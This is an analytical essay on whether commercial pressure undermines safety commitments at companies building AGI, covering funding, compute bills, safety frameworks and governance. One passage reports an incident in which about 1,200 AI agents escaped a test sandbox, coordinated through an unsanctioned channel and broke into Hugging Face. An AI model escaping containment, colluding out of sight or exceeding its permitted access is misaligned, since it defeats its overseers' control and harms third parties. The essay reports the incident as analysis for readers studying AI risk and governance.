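# Commercial pressure and safety commitments in companies building artificial general intelligence

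## Which companies are trying to build AGI, and what have they promised about safety?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Six companies explicitly aim to build it or something beyond it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Safe Superintelligence. Their leaders say the technology must be safe and benefit everyone. The companies also need very large sums of money, which come from investors, customers and parent companies that expect something in return.

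People inside and outside these companies disagree about how commercial pressure affects their safety commitments. Some argue that a company that has to raise money and sell products will gradually put products and speed first, whatever its founders intended. Others argue that caution is in the company's own interest, because an unsafe AI would ruin what it set out to build.

OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals define AGI slightly differently. OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as systems "generally smarter than humans". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that matches or outperforms people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The wording matters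 because promises depend on it. For some years money did too, because until April 2026 OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had terms that changed if OpenAI reached AGI.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity a company uses to train and run its models.

Capability research makes models more powerful, while safety research makes them less likely to cause harm or escape human control. The two overlap in practice. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give dangerous instructions and also makes it a better product. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and reports that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models. This is plausible, but it is also a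 convenient belief for a company that wants to build the most capable models anyway. OpenAI adds that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress, but this is hard to test because neither has a standard unit of measurement.

### The six companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit and can replace them at any time. When the conversion closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff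 and other investors held the rest. OpenAI gets its money from ChatGPT subscriptions, business customers and investors.

Seven former OpenAI employees, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells access to its Claude models and is a public benefit corporation with the stated purpose of securing AI's benefits "and mitigating its risks" (Anthropic, 2026). It went public in November 2026 with a record share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shareholders gained little control, since the founders keep 50.1% of general votes through a single special share, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board.

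Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory are each part of a larger, conventional listed corporation. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, funds it largely from advertising revenue. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The rocket company SpaceX has owned it since February 2026 and went public that June. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook in 2004 and still controls its parent company, Meta, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, also with advertising revenue.

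Unlike the other companies, Safe Superintelligence planned to build a safe superintelligence without releasing any products first, so that short-term commercial pressure would not affect its research. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It is private and is funded by investors. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, but Sutskever refused, and Gross left for Meta.

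Commercial pressure is the influence of investors, customers, rivals, lenders and staff shareholdings on a company's decisions, and it affects the six companies in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have to sell AI to survive. Alphabet and Meta can fund an unprofitable AI laboratory for years, though their shareholders want AI to protect their older businesses. Safe Superintelligence has no customers but still has to keep its investors willing to fund it.

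### Four kinds of promise

A safety commitment is a promise to limit, test, delay or fund something for the sake of safety. The companies have made four kinds: missions in their founding documents, frameworks with capability thresholds, pledges of resources, and promises to governments. These commitments differ widely in who can change them and what happens if a company breaks them.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the for-profit company cannot change that mission on its own. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation must approve any change in writing, after giving the Attorney General 21 days' notice. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors deciding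 safety and security issues may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas an ordinary public benefit corporation only has to balance its mission against those interests. California secured the same condition.

The weak point is that the mission does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, argued in Fortune (2026) that this omission will make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. The mission-only rule partly addresses that concern, but a director who sincerely believes that a fast release would benefit humanity most can follow the rule and still vote for one.

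OpenAI's most unusual promise is less protected than its mission. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI told both states that it would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, but it must give the California Attorney General advance notice of changes to the mission and not of changes to the Charter. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits the promise, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands.

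Anthropic's stated purpose is weak in a different way, because hardly anyone can enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, which excludes the public it is meant to benefit. The company also has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society, according to experts cited in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026).

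A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for what precautions it must take if tests show that a model has certain dangerous capabilities, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. If a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, OpenAI rates it "High" and must add safeguards and security controls. If it could open up new routes, OpenAI rates it "Critical" and must halt further development until its protections meet a higher standard. Meta's framework, as of early 2026, also had a top level at which development stops, while xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities.

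Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks. For years, companies that broke theirs risked only their reputations, but a California law, SB 53, now exposes them to penalties for breaking the frameworks they publish under it. In response, OpenAI issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and kept its Preparedness Framework as a voluntary document. The coalition Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the promise to stop development at "Critical" appears only in the voluntary one. In the enforceable one, the commitment to work with outside testers is reduced to a statement that OpenAI "may" obtain outside input. The coalition has a settled view of OpenAI, but both documents are public, so readers can check the comparison.

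Some pledges specify an amount of money or stock. Bengio and colleagues record that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, one of which includes technical work on AI resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to Ortutay. Whoever makes such a pledge can usually delay or redirect it, and nobody can sue for the money unless a contract names a recipient. Both pledges also depend on share prices. The Foundation oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, but its wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give away the faster OpenAI grows. OpenAI presents this as aligning incentives, and it may be, but it also gives the Foundation a reason to favor growth.

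Promises to governments range from voluntary to nearly contractual. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Any signatory can withdraw, at the risk of embarrassment and perhaps stricter law later. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General has much more force, because ending it requires the written consent of both parties and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. California could demand those terms because OpenAI needed the state not to object to its restructuring, while the governments in Seoul had no comparable leverage over the companies.

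### When safety and money pull apart

Much safety work costs a company nothing on balance. A bank will not pay for a chatbot that invents account balances, so a developer that fixes the fault also helps its own revenue. Safety conflicts with commercial interests only when more safety means losing money, time or market position. Bengio and colleagues give the standard example of a company that delays a release for further testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made the same point about Anthropic's public purpose, telling Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

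How often that happens depends on the kind of harm. Everyday harms fall on users and the people around them. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In a catastrophic loss of control, AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this is implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome. Altman similarly distinguishes "catastrophic harm" from "local harms".

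A company that sells a careless medical chatbot will hear from customers, lawyers and newspapers, and it can fix the next version. This pressure is weaker when the victim is not the customer. If somebody uses an image generator to make fake sexual pictures of a classmate, the developer may lose no sales, but the harm is visible and somebody complains. If humans lose control of an AI system, there may be no complaint to learn from until it is too late. Customers don't get a worse product today when a model slightly raises the odds of a catastrophe, and the company would bear only a small share of a loss that fell on everyone. But its founders and staff would be among the victims, and the argument that self-interest will make companies careful rests on this.

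Safety frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks. Most cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, while only a minority cover harms such as large-scale discrimination. A company can therefore follow its framework fully and still harm its users. A polite, reliable chatbot is also weak evidence that its maker is ready for a much more capable system.

Some events belong to both categories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned way to communicate and around 700 took part in the attack. The damage was that of a serious but ordinary hack, but it was caused by AI acting outside its developer's control,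 and OpenAI called the episode a potential loss-of-control "warning shot".

### What outsiders can see

The same episode shows how hard it is to identify commercial pressure from the record. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July; OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. This timeline is consistent with haste, but also with engineers misjudging what they were looking at. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt releases, knew about the earlier escapes.

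There is just as little evidence of restraint. The committee has twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. The public knows this only because Musk sued OpenAI and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had to testify. Kolter said the company did not push back. Outsiders don't know which models these were, how long they were delayed or what the committee feared, so they can't tell whether OpenAI gave up anything by waiting.

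Companies' statements vary with the audience. A share prospectus carries legal liability, which makes it better evidence than a blog post, but lawyers write it to reassure investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's filing played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, an investor reading the filing would underestimate how much Anthropic might give up for safety. A reader of the company's safety essays could easily overestimate it.

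Even with full minutes of a company's meetings, a researcher could not tell what the company would have done without commercial pressure. A delay that managers describe as a safety measure may also have given them time to finish the product, and a quick release may have followed clean test results. No frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable models of its time, has ever worked without rivals or funders, so there is no company free of that pressure to compare the others with.

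## Why does building AGI take so much money, and does the money push companies towards products?

The argument that money undermines safety depends on several linked claims. Stronger models need more compute. Compute costs more than donors will give, so a company turns to investors and lenders, who want returns. Those returns come from products, and product work competes with safety work for staff, compute and time before release. The conclusion is weaker if any of these claims is false, and some are much better supported than others.

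### OpenAI's search for money, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI did not expect to need much compute at first. Its founders thought that progress depended more on ideas from top researchers than on large computer clusters, as OpenAI (2024) recalled in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. It had no products, and its stated goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman still defended this arrangement in 2017, saying, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*).

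Donors gave OpenAI far less than it announced. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them that would sound "hopeless". He proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover any shortfall. Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post that OpenAI (2024) published after he sued. The cash came to $137 million, about a seventh of the announced sum. Cloud companies added credits and discounts worth at least another $100 million.

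OpenAI's founders came to see computing power as more important in 2017, according to emails the company released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that massive clusters were "very worth getting" but less important than good ideas. By June 2017, he was writing that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that a large cluster had previously let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large one, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to link hundreds of processors and run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before.

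A month later he wrote in an email that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and that he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He expected that hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. He also predicted in the email that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, so the $10 billion was hardly a careful estimate. Even so, it was more than 70 times what OpenAI's donors ever gave in cash.

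Part of this cost came from OpenAI wanting to build AGI before Google did, which meant it needed billions soon. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He also expected AI hardware to become ten times faster each year for four or five years. If he was right, a laboratory that waited could have bought the same compute for a small fraction of the price.

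It is debatable whether OpenAI's mission required it to lead the field. Not For Private Gain reports that Brockman once said OpenAI's "goal isn't to be the ones to build it". On that view, OpenAI could have stayed small and tried to influence others. OpenAI argues that leading the field lets it inspire other organizations, and a laboratory that is years behind probably has less influence over how its rivals behave. OpenAI therefore needs vast sums because of its strategy, which people who share its mission can reject.

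Musk and the other founders agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. He left in February 2018, and that December he wrote to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it published them to defend itself in court. Musk also had a motive for saying OpenAI could not fund itself, since he had wanted it to merge with his car company, Tesla. Still, people who disagreed bitterly about control of OpenAI agreed about the cost, which is fairly good evidence that donations could not have paid for the strategy. It is weaker evidence that public money could not have. Brockman's outline of July 2017 went from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then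 to a "government project", with question marks for the date.

### From the capped-profit company to the first product

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a compromise in which the nonprofit would control a new for-profit company, which could pay investors and staff a share of profits up to a cap. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI estimated at the time that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. The new company raised just over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

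In its own history, OpenAI says it built its first product to help it raise money. By 2020, the company says, raising more meant demonstrating that the technology could generate revenue before AGI arrived: "So we built our first product." It describes two other benefits as results of selling the product, not as reasons for building it. The company learned how different real-world safety was from what it had expected in the laboratory, and people began to benefit from the technology sooner.

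Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI before the company had anything to sell, so investors were willing to fund the early work on a promise. Once costs grew, they wanted evidence of revenue.

OpenAI had capped profits to limit what investors could take out of the company, but by its own account it gave up the cap to raise even more money from them. In December 2024 it wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at the scale it now required, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It converted to a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares in October 2025. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalized a $41 billion investment, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. The timing does not prove that SoftBank would have refused the old terms.

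### How large the bills have become

AI companies now use far more computing power than Sutskever's 600 processors could provide. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip far more powerful than anything on sale in 2017. Anthropic had less computing power at the end of 2025, but probably still the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

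Fundraising has grown to match the cost of building AGI. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's round was nearly 900 times all the cash it ever received from donors. Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion by going public in November, which CBS News compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

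Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator show most clearly where such sums go. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss it reported for that quarter was an accounting charge, which arose because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had gained value.

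The operating loss of $567 million is a better guide, but even that includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made an operating profit of about 15% of revenue. Mowshowitz calculated in October that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. So Anthropic does not need investors' money to keep its current business running.

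Anthropic needs the money to meet its spending commitments, which totaled about $895.4 billion by the time of the amended filing and were mostly for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit in September would cover about a sixth of it, or roughly a quarter with the proceeds of the November share sale. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, unless investors provide it.

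*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend much more on compute than its customers have committed to spend with it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic owes much of its compute bill however little they use. In June, it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. The company told prospective shareholders that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

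### Why late revenue is dangerous

In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. He added, "We're trying to keep this 10x revenue curve going" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

Even fivefold revenue growth can threaten a company's survival, because the company has to order compute long before it knows what it will earn. That month, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year, and the rate had grown more than tenfold annually for three years. Suppose a company in this position expects another tenfold rise and orders $100 billion of compute for the following year. If revenue reaches $140 billion, it can pay. If revenue grows only fivefold, to $70 billion, the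 company is $30 billion short before paying salaries. It is worse off still if the predicted growth comes a year late, because the compute bill is due on the original date. The order is hypothetical, but it shows how a forecast that is wrong by a year can ruin a company whose product is selling extremely well.

Ordering too little compute is also costly. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter mainly on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. It responded by committing to more long-term capacity, which makes each unit of compute cheaper but means the company could lose more if demand is lower than expected. Rivals can also make the forecast wrong by cutting prices. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though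 higher usage more than made up for it.

Fixed bills affect safety because they come due even if a company delays a model. Anthropic has well over $100 billion available and its operating loss is small by comparison, so for now it could hold back one model for a few weeks or months of extra testing without going bankrupt. The financial pressure against slowing all its models for several years is much stronger, because the company signed its contracts expecting rapid growth.

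OpenAI is in a similar position. It had more than $1.4 trillion in long-term obligations in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026). By then it had also started showing advertisements in ChatGPT to free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. Advertising helps pay for free access, which fits OpenAI's mission, but the nonprofit of 2015 probably would not have chosen it.

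Anthropic linked money to products just as directly when it announced its $30 billion funding round that February. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company would use the investment to continue building "enterprise-grade products and models". So there is good evidence that large-scale funding leads to products at both companies, but it is less clear that the products are what crowd out safety.

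### Do products or capability research take more from safety?

The main uses for chips at a company that trains AI models are serving customers, capability research and safety research. A chip can do only one of these at a time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asked whether the compute should come from serving customers or from capability research if a regulator wanted more safety research.

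In Gan's model, a company starts with 45% of its compute serving customers, 50% in capability research and 5% in safety research. Gan assumed these shares, choosing them to be roughly realistic. The model covers the 18 months from when AI can do a programmer's job to when it outperforms top experts, and total compute doubles every six months. Without any change of policy, humans in the model have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. Gan took that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. Starting from 25% instead lowers all the risks but does not change which source of compute is better.

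The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so halving that compute slows progress to about 71% of its original pace. Because total compute keeps growing, the company would then finish in about 22 months instead of 18. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use, and the pace of the other half also rises with the square root of compute. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

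Taking the compute from customers reduces their service but keeps new capabilities on schedule. If it comes from capability research instead, customers keep their current share of compute but wait longer for better models. Slower research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, though it exposes people to each level of danger for longer. Gan compared the two options with the same total loss to customers, equivalent to about two months of average service.

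| Who gives up compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Risk of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

The last row assumes that customers could never use more than 45% of the compute, so finishing capability research early would free up nothing they could use, and slowing it would hurt them little. If customers could immediately use all the compute that capability research no longer needed, finishing late would hurt them a lot, and Gan finds that the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. The timing matters more than the source. Taking compute from customers mainly at the start, when knowledge can still protect against most of the danger, cuts the risk to about 51%.

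The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to capability research. Because of the diminishing returns, the larger that share, the less time a company loses by giving up a percentage point of it. At a 50% share, giving up a point causes a delay of about three days. Gan finds that above a 64% share, at this budget, taking compute from capability research causes less delay than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use.

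Gan then compared this threshold with Anthropic's accounts. Compute for paying customers made up at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to other uses. That share is above the threshold, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability work.

Besides capability research, the 73% includes safety research, free users and the company's own use of its models, and the share for capability research alone could be below 64%. Kahn's figures from the same filing suggest an even smaller share for customers, with $2.4 billion spent to serve them and $9.7 billion spent on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The two counts probably group costs differently, but paying customers account for well under a third in both.

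Anthropic's spending on research is evidence against the simplest version of the funding argument, in which products take over a research laboratory. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers only a little more than doubled. The company used much of the difference to buy research compute. Gan suggests that Anthropic, which describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab", sells less computing power than customers would buy so that it can keep more for research. A company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would sell that computing power instead.

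OpenAI seems to have moved the other way. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Serving ChatGPT's users may well account for the difference, although total spending grew so fast that research could have received more chips even as its share fell.

Safety research usually competes for compute mainly with capability research. Using rough labels, Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute during one week of 2026. If that week was typical, doubling safety's share would require only a small cut to other research. A shortage of chips therefore cannot fully explain why the share is so low.

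But capability research is itself commercial, because today's research produces next year's product. Investors value these companies at hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect that product to be much better. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, investors are paying directly for capability research, and current products partly serve to fund it. Commercial pressure would then threaten safety mainly by making companies rush towards more powerful models, and limiting what they sell today would do little to prevent that.

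Gan's model cannot show what a company would choose for itself, because it has a regulator who cares about catastrophe and customers, and it leaves out revenue, debts and the reactions of rivals. A company with fixed compute bills would lose income immediately if it took chips from customers, and would risk falling behind if it took them from capability research. Gan's answer may be right for society even if no company would adopt it alone.

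Compute is also the easiest of the three resources to measure. A product needs engineers, managers and a release date too, and Gan's shares don't show whether a company moved a safety researcher to a product team or allowed two weeks for a test that needed six.

### Can a company avoid the pressure?

Safe Superintelligence shows that a company can raise large sums without selling products. It raised $1 billion within about three months of its founding in 2024. In March 2025, investors valued it at $30 billion, although it had about 20 employees and no revenue. In July 2026, Nvidia agreed to a partnership that would expand the company's compute about tenfold, and it planned to invest $5 billion.

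Safe Superintelligence's investors are willing to wait for a return, largely because of Sutskever's reputation, which few other founders could match. Nvidia also has its own reason to be patient, since its investment will help pay for chips that it sells.

The sums are large for a company without customers but small for this industry. Nvidia's planned $5 billion is slightly less than the $5.56 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gan. OpenAI also raised its first billion from investors before it had a product. Investors will evidently fund research without products up to a certain scale, and that scale has risen since 2019, though nobody has yet raised $100 billion this way.

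Safe Superintelligence may not need $100 billion, because it has no customers to serve and Sutskever may have ideas that make his research cheaper. If it builds a safe superintelligence on a tenth of its rivals' budget, the claim that stronger models require ever more compute will look much weaker. So far, the company has shown that a lab can postpone commercial pressure, but not that it can compete at the frontier while doing so.

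Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, so the lab does not have to persuade venture capitalists or sell its own shares, but it does have to compete for resources inside Google. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 processors for its Go-playing program AlphaGo from Google Brain, then a separate Google laboratory. Apparently, Brain's own large experiments used up DeepMind's quotas. This was gossip from a rival, but such problems are common in large companies.

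Outside customers now also compete for Google's chips. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud companies, including Alphabet, and Safe Superintelligence uses Google's chips too. Alphabet therefore has to choose between giving computing capacity to Google DeepMind and selling it to Google DeepMind's rivals. Outsiders cannot see how it chooses, and Epoch AI could not give a clear figure for Google DeepMind's compute because the chips belong to the parent company.

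Google has a rich parent company, but it does not appear noticeably more relaxed than OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that the need to raise money is not the main reason for haste. Quiroz-Gutierrez counted Google among four companies that between them seemed to release a new model every couple of months. xAI, another of the four, also has a rich parent company. Axios described xAI as using SpaceX's money to speed up its work, at a time when several governments were investigating its Grok model for generating sexual images of people without their consent.

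Their parent companies' shareholders still exert some pressure, but neither laboratory has to sell AI to survive. Their pace therefore suggests that rivalry would keep companies building AGI moving quickly even if money were no problem. Amodei gave the same reason for Anthropic's pace, saying that if it sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company."

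## If an unsafe superintelligence would defeat the mission, why does that not settle the matter?

Fear of losing to rivals gives these companies a reason to hurry. Their own missions give them what looks like a decisive reason not to:

1. The company exists so that AGI will benefit humanity.
2. A superintelligence that nobody could control would harm everyone, including the company's owners and staff.
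3. So no amount of funding or market share can justify building one unsafely.

Anyone who accepts the first two claims will find the conclusion hard to reject. Even an owner who cared only about money should accept it, because they would lose their money in a catastrophe too. OpenAI has written that "obviously" nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it and align it (make it reliably do what people intend). Yet OpenAI and its rivals keep building more powerful models, and their leaders don't see this as inconsistent.

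### How OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence put the argument

OpenAI went furthest in its Charter, where it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. Its promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project close to AGI, and to assist it instead, follows from this. If the aim is for AGI to go well, it does not matter who builds it, and two careful companies racing at the end would only leave less time for precautions. Not For Private Gain finds the same ranking in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which any wish to build AGI must give way to the charitable purpose.

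In 2023 OpenAI gave this promise and its cap on profits as two reasons it would not be tempted to deploy something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". It has since given up the cap, and Altman left the promise out of his April 2026 principles. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June, so Euronews (2026) may go too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But Altman now asks much less of the company. He expects "periods" when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers to solve safety problems before going further, which a company can do without giving up any customers.

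Even in its original form, the promise let OpenAI decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for that help. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, judged that Anthropic was winning the race and "beating OpenAI at its own game" (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, and could defend this by questioning whether Anthropic is close enough to AGI or safe enough. The Charter names nobody who could overrule OpenAI's judgment.

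OpenAI has also shortened its mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the cut to 2024, when OpenAI reduced several sentences to one about benefiting all of humanity. The argument that an unsafe superintelligence would defeat the mission does not depend on the word "safely", because a disaster for all of humanity would not benefit humanity.

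Sutskever and his co-founders based Safe Superintelligence's business plan on this argument, giving the company "one goal and one product". Hetzner (2024) noted that they did not explain how it would pay its bills or earn a return for its investors. The founders also planned to make their AI more capable "as fast as possible" while always keeping safety ahead. A company can do both only if it can tell whether safety is ahead, and they gave no way to measure that.

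Altman and Brockman made the strongest recent statement on 30 November 2026, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

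In the same post, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". This is consistent, since AI can become smarter without escaping human control, but how much smarter depends on where the limits are. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not.

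### Safe enough, in whose judgment?

No company will think its own superintelligence is unsafe, so a company that trusts its safeguards can agree that an unsafe one would defeat the mission and still keep building. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not tie that promise to any test result, so it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

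Their belief may be sincere and still be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei more asserts than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. People who think nobody can build superintelligence safely also have little reason to join a company that is trying to, and some who come to think so resign, which leaves the decision to people who are more confident.

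Competition between companies makes this worse, even if all of them are honest and none is greedy. Suppose six companies each estimate the danger, and some guess too high and others too low. The company with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to go ahead, and that estimate is probably too low. So the first superintelligence may well come from a company that has underestimated the risk.

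Outside checks could correct this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can tell Anthropic, and perhaps the public, that a model is dangerous, but cannot stop the company.

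OpenAI's proposed yardstick, perplexity, does not solve the problem either. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI treats it as a rough measure of a model's intelligence. It can show that a model is getting smarter but not whether anyone can control it. Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is much closer to what matters, though someone would still have to decide how much monitoring is enough.

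### The danger is uncertain and the revenue is not

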